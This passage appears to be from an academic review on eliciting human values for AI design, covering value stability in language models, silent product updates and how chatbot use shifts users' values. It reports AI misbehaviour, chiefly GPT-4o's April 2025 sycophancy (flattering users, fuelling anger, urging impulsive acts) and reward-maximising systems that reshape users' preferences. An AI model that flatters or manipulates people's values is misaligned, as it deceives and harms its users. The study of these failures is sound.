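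The best evidence for this objection comes from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). The researchers used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They reworded questions, asked related questions on the same topic, switched between multiple choice and open answers, and translated between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models gave fairly consistent answers throughout. They were at least as consistent as human participants on rewording and related questions, where the researchers could compare the two. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones.

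Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went further and argued that coherent value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices formed a consistent ranking. This ranking persisted when they translated the questions into seven languages, rephrased them, changed the capitalisation or put unrelated text before them.

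None of these variations gives the model information about the user, a memory of earlier conversations or a different job. The evidence therefore supports stability across ways of asking a question, whereas personalisation changes the model's situation.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) kept the method of paired choices but varied the task. Five models chose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices.

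In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Two traits had objective answers, such as life expectancy, and four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes". The researchers tested whether each model's choices on each trait differed between each pair of tasks, and 37 per cent of the 300 tests were significant. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 37 per cent of tests, and rewording did so in 10 per cent. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, did so in 5 per cent, about what chance alone would produce.

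The other experiment used 50 outcomes, ranging from a gift of one dollar to nuclear war. The overall ranking was nearly the same in all five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. This criterion is easy to meet, because five settings give ten pairs to compare. In a single comparison, 21.9 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly.

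Some of the changes were serious. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did this for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates, or how much of one outcome a model would give up for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. This exaggerates the effect of the task, because noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. Two settings differed on average by a factor of 1.55.

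These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model's choices may be consistent within each setting and still differ between settings. In both experiments, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive to the task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. With only five models, this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect more capable models to be less sensitive.

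The study is limited evidence about personalisation because its prompts contained no facts about a user. It also can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what the model infers the user expects. The distinction matters little for elicitation, because a participant sees the same answer in either case.

Some values may vary less than others across situations but still change when an operator instructs the model. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 models and found that their answers clustered more tightly than people's. They then described situations to the models that varied in economic pressure, community risk, social norms and hierarchy. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. But when the researchers deliberately tried to change values in two smaller models, they classed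 benevolence as adjustable by prompt alone in both.

How values are measured also affects how stable they look. *STONIC* (2026) compares how models rank the ten Schwartz values when they rate statements, choose between conflicting options and answer freely. Across 17 model configurations, the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Most people who use a chatbot see its free answers, so a questionnaire given to the model is a rough guide to the values they encounter.

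The objection therefore holds for the broad order of a model's expressed values and for changes of wording, but it is much weaker when the considerations are closely balanced. Every model in these experiments would presumably rank preventing a nuclear war above receiving a dollar. But people ask assistants about harder choices, such as whether to report a colleague or how much of a diagnosis to share with a parent, where a small shift can change the answer.

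### What participants can report

People who use the same product may thus be judging noticeably different behaviour. The tailoring term T in the earlier model of a single rating represents this difference. One experiment suggests that it has little effect on average ratings. *Tailored to you* (2026) compares two kinds of personalised chatbot, one using memory and one using a survey, with an unpersonalised control over several sessions. Neither personalised chatbot differed significantly from the control in ratings of how appropriate its responses were, and both differences were less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Competence ratings rose over the sessions, but at much the same rate in all groups.

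An average may be enough for some researchers, but it can hide opposite reactions that cancel out. Suppose 50 participants mostly ask their assistant for advice and 50 mostly argue with it about politics. If Kelley and Riedl's results carry over to real users, the first group's assistants will question their users' assumptions more than an unpersonalised assistant would, and the second group's assistants will concede more in arguments. When asked whether the assistant respects their judgement, the first group might give an average rating of 3 out of 7 and the second group 5. The study would report an average of 4, and a designer might conclude that the participants were neutral.

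A wide spread of ratings would be a warning sign that participants' assistants differ, but it could also come from differences between the participants. To help separate the two, researchers can record which product and settings each participant uses and whether memory is on. They can also follow Wang and colleagues and have every participant give their own assistant the same few prompts. Storing the answers with the ratings would let researchers estimate how much the assistants differ, without the company's help. The number of prompts has to stay small, because participants in the pilot tests dropped out when the survey got longer. Finding out why the assistants differ takes more information, and Wang and colleagues ask companies to explain how their personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised or synthetic user profiles.

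Indirect stakeholders, who are affected by someone else's use of an AI system, have no personalised version of their own to report on. In the study *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 participants created software with ChatGPT, and personal information about them changed what it produced. They generally liked this when it saved them effort, and they edited the result when it didn't match their intentions. People who later use such software can't compare it with what another developer's account would have produced, and they probably don't know that a stranger's profile influenced it. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot who was to blame for a quarrel, the other person doesn't see the answer. A researcher can interview that person about AI advice in general or show them a sample answer, but the sample may differ from the advice that affected them.

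## How updates change the system after it was studied

Even if a researcher records every participant's settings and compares their assistants using the same few prompts, the findings describe the product as it was in the week of the study. The developer can change it the following week for all users at once, including those who have never opened the settings menu.

### Kinds of update

A new model is the easiest update to notice because the company announces it, gives it a new name or number, and usually adds it to a menu.

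Developers also train an existing model further and keep its name. Users saw "GPT-4o" in the menu before and after OpenAI updated that model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, the company tested many small training changes separately, combined them and evaluated the result.

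A change to the system prompt needs no training and can take effect overnight. Some companies publish dated versions of the prompts for their own chat apps, but a bank or school that builds a chatbot on someone else's model rarely has a reason to.

Many chatbots search the web or a company's files before they answer, which engineers call retrieval. If a clinic replaces its leaflet on a vaccine, its chatbot may give different advice the next morning, although nobody has changed the model or its instructions. The clinic may not think of this as an update, so patients are unlikely to hear about it.

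Recommender systems that learn continuously have no clear versions. Users' clicks change later rankings, and the company announces at most a redesign of the ranking rules. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that such learning could remove values that designers built in.

Finally, developers withdraw models. Users notice this immediately, and researchers lose the chance to repeat a study on the same system.

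### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI says that to train such an update, it first teaches a pre-trained model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover, for example, whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

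For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

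OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. Results on its standard test sets generally looked good, but none of the test sets it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

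OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone who surveyed ChatGPT users that week would have collected opinions about at least three systems under one name: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a changed system prompt. Participants probably could not have told the researcher which one they had used, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not actively announced it.

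The A/B test resembles a small elicitation study, and its failure illustrates a problem with inferring values from clicks. A click records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, but a person can enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and still value honest advice. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

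OpenAI published its longer account within a week of the withdrawal and described its diagnosis as an early one. The account gives no figures for how sycophantic each version was, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

### Which training step changes expressed values

Experiments on smaller models can separate the training steps that OpenAI changed together. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these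 classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

Averaging the probabilities over all answers on a topic gives the model's expressed value on that topic. The drift for a stance is then simply

drift = average probability after training − average probability before training.

The first training step, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate example answers. When the smallest Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial exercises, hardly became more neutral (0.01), but its support for immigration rose by 0.15. The examples leaned the same way, as 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat material was neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca material was supportive.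 Developers normally use these collections to teach a model to follow instructions, so they could shift its expressed values without meaning to.

The second step, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues report that this step caused "minimal to no value drift" with two popular public datasets, but that is too strong for some of their results. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with one training algorithm and by 0.27 with another, which isn't far below the 0.38 from fine-tuning.

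They suspected that the better and worse answers in these datasets differed mostly in style. To test this, they generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. The outcome depended on the training algorithm. With PPO, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, the model's support for immigration barely changed whichever side the training favoured. DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite stance.

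This suggests a possible explanation for the GPT-4o case. Feedback changes expressed values little when the preferred and rejected answers convey similar values. But if users regularly reward agreement, the preferred answers are consistently more agreeable, and the model can learn that difference. The experiments can't confirm this for GPT-4o, a far larger model that OpenAI trained on its own data. Bhatia and colleagues do, however, cite a later blog post by Engels and colleagues that also attributes the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini mainly to supervised fine-tuning.

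### Successive versions compared

Most comparisons of released versions are about politics. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*. The newer models appeared less left-leaning, but their personality profiles still resembled those of progressives.

Scores on political questionnaires can be misleading, though. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording the prompts or fine-tuning a model changed its score on the test. Fine-tuning on politically neutral text had much the same effect as fine-tuning on political text. A lower score for a newer version is therefore weak evidence that the developer changed anything political.

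Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Tunes*, instead used 200 questions based on real changes in regulation. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic these questions every week for 36 weeks. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new releases.

The changes don't always go in the same direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports how evenly models treat politically opposed prompts, in tone and in helpfulness, on a scale where 100 per cent means fully consistent treatment.

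| Company | Average consistency of selected releases, oldest first (per cent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 40.4; GPT-5 64.7; GPT-5.1 52.1; GPT-5.2 43.0; GPT-5.5 57.2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 54.4; Grok 4 50.5; Grok 4.1 Fast 67.5; Grok 4.2 60.1; Grok 4.3 48.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 44.4; Claude Opus 4.6 48.3; Claude Opus 4.7 51.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.7; Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.6 |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, based on about 500 prompts, also reports an improvement with GPT-5. On the consistency test, most of that gain had disappeared by GPT-5.2. A study that found users satisfied with GPT-5's even-handedness would have been a poor guide to the model two releases later.

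An update can also affect some users more than others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations and varying the user's political identity. The two releases differed in which users they answered and what they told them. The comparison doesn't explain why Grok changed, and nobody can collect more data on the older release because xAI no longer offers it.

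### Changes under the same name

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) gave five chatbot configurations the same two tasks twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using their ordinary chat interfaces. The chatbots scored the long-term effect of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, and that of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. These judgements depend on facts as well as values, so they measure expressed values only indirectly.

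For much of the month the answers were fairly stable. When a Claude or Gemini configuration scored the same action twice, 25 days apart, its two scores differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. Most pairs of different chatbots differed more than that on a single day (0.67 to 0.88 points). Part of the drift probably came from Vasilyev changing the order of the items daily, but the service itself also seems to have changed three times.

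On 27 September, the French company Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat product. The most obvious sign was a renamed option. After the move, the chatbot's comments on the presidential actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its scores became milder. Mistral mentioned the move in its release notes, but it moved accounts in phases, so two people could have been using different systems on the same day.

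Claude Sonnet 5 changed on only six days, when it gave its knowledge cutoff as August instead of the usual January 2026. On those days its comments were also about 16 per cent longer, and it rated the reforms as less effective and less controversial. It returned to normal for one day in the middle of this period. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

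Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral answers on five days between 15 and 21 September. The share of presidential actions that it scored as zero, normally no more than 2.5 per cent, rose to 8 per cent at one effort setting and 14 per cent at another. Nothing in the interface or in the model's statements about itself revealed the change, so a team interviewing Opus 5 users that week would not have known that the model's behaviour was unusual. The change ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused it. Picking out unusual days after seeing the data can exaggerate a difference, so Vasilyev also compared all days before the release with all days after it, and still found a significant difference on 11 of 12 measures.

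Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) face the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper criticises such studies for not stating how small a change they could detect. That matters because models vary even without an update. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, they found that a single version's answers contradicted each other in 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of cases when they repeated the question.

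A system's behaviour can also change over time without an update. In the data behind *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as their repeated conversations continued over four weeks, though the users' own states showed no detectable shift. The cause could be the model, the product around it or the growing conversation history.

A product's name is therefore not enough to identify what participants judged. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats the date on which a provider served a model as part of the system under study, along with the model version. Elicitation studies could easily do the same by recording the date of every session, which would let researchers check later whether an update happened during their study. The dates would not reveal the variance of V, the version term in the earlier model of a single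 rating, because all these measurements concern a chatbot's answers and not how people rate them.

### Which findings expire

Findings about a feature are the most likely to become outdated when a system is updated. Suppose a team surveyed Mistral's users in early September 2026 and found that they wanted longer explanations. By the end of the month, the comments in Vasilyev's test were almost three times as long. The team's finding was correct at the time, but a designer who acted on it in October might have lengthened explanations that were already long enough.

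A finding about a broad value such as honesty can still apply after such changes. A team could have used the same finding to judge GPT-4o before the April update, while the update was live and after it was withdrawn. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) explain in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that abstract values guide people across many situations and times, while a concrete version of a value can become outdated. One abstract value can also support opposite conclusions. In their example, one person defends a polluting factory because its jobs benefit the community, and another opposes it because its pollution harms the community.

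Designers find it hard to predict how a value will work in practice as a system changes. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, 18 designers each chose one value from a list of ten and spent 20 minutes sketching an AI product set three years in the future. In interviews afterwards, several described having to imagine how their values might change once people used the product. A product manager with 24 years of experience spoke of "speculating about how my values might need to evolve or adapt". The researchers conclude that participants consistently struggled to anticipate such changes, but do not say how many did.

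The researchers illustrate the problem with a hypothetical product designed around ownership. At first, ownership might mean that users can customise and control the product. As the system adapts to how people use it, ownership might come to mean seeing what the system has done and being able to correct it. The study did not follow any product into use. Participants in the study itself worked with AI tools of their choice, and the researchers acknowledge that the model version and earlier interactions probably affected the tools' suggestions.

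If the meaning of ownership changed in this way, a survey's finding that users value it could remain true while the list of features based on that finding became obsolete. The designers would have to ask users what they now meant by ownership before deciding what to build.

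## How using the system changes people's values

The designers who tried to imagine what ownership would come to mean were guessing how their users would change. Such changes are hard to foresee, partly because a personalised system and its user respond to each other.

### A loop between user and system

Suppose a video service recommends more marathon training videos to someone who has finished two. The person watches several, partly because they are at the top of the page. The service records this as further evidence of an interest in marathons and adjusts its recommendations again. Some of that interest existed before and some came from the recommendations, but the viewing record doesn't separate the two.

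*What Should Be Considered to Support well-being with AI* (Nakao, 2024) describes a running app that sends a reminder when its user hasn't run for a while and awards badges for distance, speed and frequency. Users who chase the badges can strain their legs until running becomes harder than before. This happened to Nakao, who needed rehabilitation in hospital.

Nakao argues that developers can design how an app responds to behaviour, but can hardly predict what it will be doing after months or years of use. Each response depends on what the user did, which depended on earlier responses. People might overdo one kind of exercise or eat too much of one kind of food, and end up less healthy than they would have been without the app. Nakao therefore wants groups of users to be able to revise such systems after release.

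This is one person's experience, reported in a position paper without data. Reminders and badges are also fairly crude, so the injury may have happened only because the app pushed too hard, whether or not it adapted to the user. The case also concerns behaviour rather than values, since Nakao may have valued health just as much in the hospital as before. Elicitation becomes difficult if a runner comes to care more about badges than about health, and then rates the app highly because it awards so many.

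In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, Kudina (2023) argues that the values people use to judge a technology develop along with it. This adds to a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, developers can still change it easily but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is too established to change easily. If values shift in the meantime, people will also judge those effects by different standards from those they started with.

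### New values for new problems

*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) draws on the philosopher John Dewey to explain how using a technology can change people's values. It treats values as tools that people use to judge situations, carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others. Change starts with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong but nobody can yet name the problem. People's immediate reaction conflicts with the values they brought along. They look into the problem, try out solutions, and may reinterpret an old value or arrive at a new one. If many people reach the same answer in many situations, it becomes part of what their society values.

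The example from AI is explainability, which van de Poel (2022), in a summary also titled *Understanding technology-induced value change*, calls a "(somewhat) new value". It arose because machine-learning systems can reach decisions in ways that people can't follow. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan and no employee can say why. The applicant feels wronged because they were given no reason. Familiar values such as accuracy and privacy don't cover this complaint, since the prediction may be accurate and the bank may have kept the data private. When patients and job applicants have the same complaint, people start to expect explanations from such systems in general.

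Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three patterns, and illustrate them with older technologies:

- In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for one situation. When Google introduced Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, in 2013, it presented privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. That was little help to people nearby, who couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming them, and they came up with other ideas of what privacy required.
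- In value adaptation, the new interpretation spreads to other situations. Online services had treated permanent storage as a benefit, until old photos and search results began to cost people jobs. After many separate disputes, Europeans gained a "right to be forgotten" in 2014.
- In value emergence, a new value appears that isn't an adaptation of an old one. Their example is sustainability.

The boundary between new and existing values is unclear. Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the right to be forgotten might be an old idea applied to new technology, because British law had let some offenders leave their convictions behind since 1974. Their account doesn't cover how often or how fast values change.

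It does help explain how a fixed list of values goes out of date. A list written before opaque models became common might have left out explainability. People might also put privacy first both before and after Glass but mean different things by it.

Sometimes only the relative importance of values changes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety became more important compared with values such as privacy and democracy, and this shift later partly reversed. The PVQ can detect such changes among the values it covers.

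### An experiment with three chatbots

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot changes how people rank their values. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 200 adults in the United States to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group, with 50 in each.

All participants completed three rounds in one session, which typically took about half an hour. In each round, they read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in part of a values questionnaire. The dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a 23-year-old who looks after a younger sibling has signed a lease two hours away while the family is running out of money.

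Only the second round involved AI. The three chatbot groups discussed the dilemma with their model for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had instructed the models to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The control group read a fixed AI-generated text that they couldn't reply to. It was about 350 words long and restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

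The questionnaire was a revised PVQ with 57 items. Rahman and colleagues split it into three parts of 19 items, so that nobody answered the same item twice. They had checked with 100 other people that the parts gave similar scores, and they varied the order. The main outcome was personal focus:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

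Each term is the average score for a group of neighbouring values. Openness to change includes self-direction and stimulation, self-enhancement includes power and achievement, conservation includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence consists of benevolence and universalism. The weights reflect the number of items. A positive result means someone values personal interests more than relations with others.

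All four groups began with personal focus scores slightly below zero. After the conversation, scores had risen more than in the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Someone's score would rise by 0.43 if they answered three of the seven personal items one step higher on the six-point scale and changed no other answers.

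Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, as participants put more weight on their own success. Their raw ratings for self-transcendence, which covers concern for others, changed little. The self-transcendence score fell largely because the scoring subtracts the average rating, which had risen somewhat.

The differences from the control group had almost disappeared by the third round, which had a new dilemma and no AI. They ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's had risen by 0.11. So the control group's rise accounted for about a third of the narrowing, and the chatbot groups' scores had not quite returned to where they started.

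Participants' value rankings didn't become detectably more alike, and neither did their advice, though each person's advice echoed words and ideas from their own conversation. Participants rated the three chatbots about equally, and these ratings didn't predict whose values had shifted. Asking users whether they like or trust an assistant would therefore be a poor way to find those it has influenced.

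The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so extra thinking time may explain part of the effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects the Western outlook of commercial models, but the experiment didn't test this. The person asking for advice in each dilemma had their own plans at stake, and the conversations may simply have focused on those plans. Participants were also advising strangers, and might have been more affected by dilemmas of their own or had firmer views about them.

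### What a changed score can mean

A different score on a second questionnaire does not show that someone's values have changed. There are at least three other possible explanations, and each needs a different check.

| What happened | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | A chat about a job offer brings ambition to mind | The score returns to its old level after a delay |
| A changed reading of the question | After a year with an image generator, "having new ideas" makes someone think of writing prompts | The person explains the item differently from before |
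| Learning what one already valued | Someone reads a chatbot's stored notes and realises how much privacy matters to them | Their earlier choices already fit that value |
| Value change | A runner starts to put achievement above health | The change lasts, shows up outside running and departs from earlier choices |

Priming means that recent experience makes certain ideas come to mind more easily for a while. Rahman and colleagues interpret their result as priming, and the quick return supports this interpretation. They also point out that a brief shift can still matter, because people often consult a chatbot while making a decision.

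A change in how people read a questionnaire item is harder to separate from a change in their values, because a change in what they take a value to mean counts as value change too. Someone's value has changed if they now understand privacy more broadly wherever it comes up, but not if they only understand one sentence in the questionnaire differently. The scores look the same in both cases, so researchers have to ask participants what they had in mind.

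Dewey held that judging a situation can create a value that did not exist before. On that view, there may be no fact about whether the person who read the chatbot's notes valued privacy all along. Researchers can still check how she behaved earlier, such as whether she used to refuse loyalty cards.

### How stable value rankings are

People's Schwartz value rankings are fairly stable, which is a good reason to doubt that a few conversations transform them. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research that found people's broader value hierarchies change gradually, over years. The students who took the PVQ twice, weeks apart, also gave fairly similar answers. Most of the people Kirk and colleagues contacted after 22 months still endorsed their old statements about AI.

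However, the student studies date from long before chatbots, and their correlations would not show a rise in personal focus that all participants shared. Stable values can also change when someone deliberately tries to change them. Rahman and colleagues mention a 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen benevolence, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later.

A single session can't show whether the shifts add up with repeated use. Suppose each conversation raises personal focus by 0.4 points, and a fraction r of any existing shift remains when the next conversation begins. After many conversations, the shift just after each one approaches 0.4 / (1 − r). If nothing remains between conversations, it stays at 0.4, but if half remains, it approaches 0.8. The third round of the experiment suggests that little remains, at least after one conversation. Even if little remains,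 someone who consults a chatbot before every major decision would make each one with temporarily shifted priorities.

Stable rankings are also compatible with the changes that van de Poel and Kudina describe, because the PVQ's ten basic values include neither privacy nor explainability. A person could rank security third for thirty years while completely changing their mind about how much privacy a camera should allow or how much explanation a loan decision should come with.

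### When the answer depends on when you ask

Where use does change values, the timing of a study can determine its result. Suppose a developer is choosing between two plans for a writing assistant. Under plan A, it comments on the user's drafts. Under plan B, it writes the text itself. One user initially cares about having her own voice, but a month with plan B leads her to care more about free time. Plan A doesn't change her values. She would score the plans out of ten as follows:

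| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| By her initial values | 6 | 4 |
| By the values that plan B produces | 5 | 8 |

She sincerely prefers A if researchers ask her before she uses the assistant, and sincerely prefers B if they ask after a month of B. Suppose the developer instead gives each plan to a different group of people like her. After a month, plan A's users give it 6 and plan B's users give it 8. B appears to be the better design, even though its score rose from 4 to 8 without any improvement in the assistant.

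*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically how an AI system can change what a person wants. Developers usually train a system to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores each action and its result. The standard approach assumes that one fixed function represents what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times.

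They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a way of choosing actions) is best according to every θ that the person could reach. The writing assistant example is normatively ambiguous if A and B are the only options. More information about the user doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a developer who knew exactly which values she holds today would still have to decide whether those or last month's should count.

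One option is to score each moment by the values the person has at that moment. Plan A then earns 6 points every month, while plan B earns 4 in the first month and 8 in every later one. They tie at 12 points after two months, and B leads by 20 to 18 after three. A system trained to maximise the total over three months or more would choose B and change the user's values along the way, even if nobody intended this. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have a similar incentive. Planning over a shorter period would remove the incentive in this example, but it might encourage clickbait, which gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later.

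Scoring everything by the initial values selects plan A, but this rule has its own problems. If someone believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns their preferences, the rule gives the system a reason to preserve those beliefs. The rule doesn't even guarantee that values stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

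Scoring everything by the values people end up with gives the system even more freedom to influence them, because their earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade or flatter them.

The paper compares eight objectives. Each either allows undesirable influence in some example or is so cautious that doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy. The examples are deliberately tiny, so they prove that an objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail in a real product. Because θ covers moods and beliefs as well as values, a change in θ is not necessarily a change in values.

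### Which changes are legitimate

Few people would want a technology that never changed anyone's values. A good tutor may lead a pupil to enjoy mathematics, and someone may start using a therapy chatbot because they want to care less about other people's approval. But some people would object if a recommender made someone care more about fame. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story behind an example, while keeping the numbers the same, can change whether the influence seems acceptable. If so, the numbers alone aren't enough to determine which changes in values are legitimate.

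They nevertheless propose a cautious test, called unambiguous desirability. A system passes if it scores at least as high as having no system by every set of values the person could reach. Suppose having no writing assistant scores 5 by the user's initial values and 4 by her later ones. Plan A passes, with 6 and 5. Plan B fails, because its initial score of 4 is below 5. But if having no assistant scored only 3 by her initial values, both plans would pass, so the test couldn't be used to choose between them. A system also fails if it scores below having no system by even one reachable set of values, including values the person would hold only after being manipulated.

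Another criterion compares people's values with those they would have developed without the system. It allows people to move away from their initial values. However, it treats the values they would otherwise have developed as the standard, and Carroll and colleagues object that this gives up on helping people do better. It is also hard to apply, since researchers can't observe the same person's life both with and without the system.

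Others would judge a change by the values people would hold if they were better informed or free of certain biases. Somebody then has to decide what counts as a bias, and developers could easily mistake their own values for the corrected ones.

Another option is to let people decide how they want to change. Nakao cites the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that people should be able to shape who they become through the technology they use. The writing assistant's user might say in advance that she would be glad to care less about her own voice, which would make plan B much easier to defend. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to represent such wishes, though they suggest adding one. But a system that can change someone's values can probably also change which values they wish they had.

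Van de Poel and Kudina argue that changing a value can be a reasonable response to a problem that the old values can't handle. One test of a new value, then, is whether it helps to solve the problem that prompted it. Explainability does well on this test, because a refused applicant who knows the reason can dispute it. One difficulty is that people judge success by values that are themselves changing, so a runner who no longer cares about health might see no problem left to solve. Van de Poel and Kudina accept that people judge the situation and their values together, but they add that whether a solution works depends largely on the external world, where the runner's leg would still be injured.

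## Asking people again, during use

To find out whether a runner still cares about health after a year of using an app, researchers have to ask again. With in-situ elicitation, participants judge behaviour they have encountered while using the system themselves. Researchers can repeat the questions to see whether the earlier answers still hold.

### Three methods, six people

Pommeranz and colleagues made an early attempt at this in 2012, arguing that a value takes on a concrete meaning in each situation. For example, a nursing-home resident may value privacy and still accept some monitoring by a system that detects falls. Lee and Law recount in *Value Reflection* (2023) that the participants took photographs, labelled them with values and then explained in an interview why they had taken them.

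For a week, six people with different jobs and family situations took pictures at work and at home and labelled them in their own words. They filled in the PVQ the day before the interview. Pommeranz and colleagues chose this order so that the questionnaire would not influence the photographs and the interview would not influence the questionnaire.

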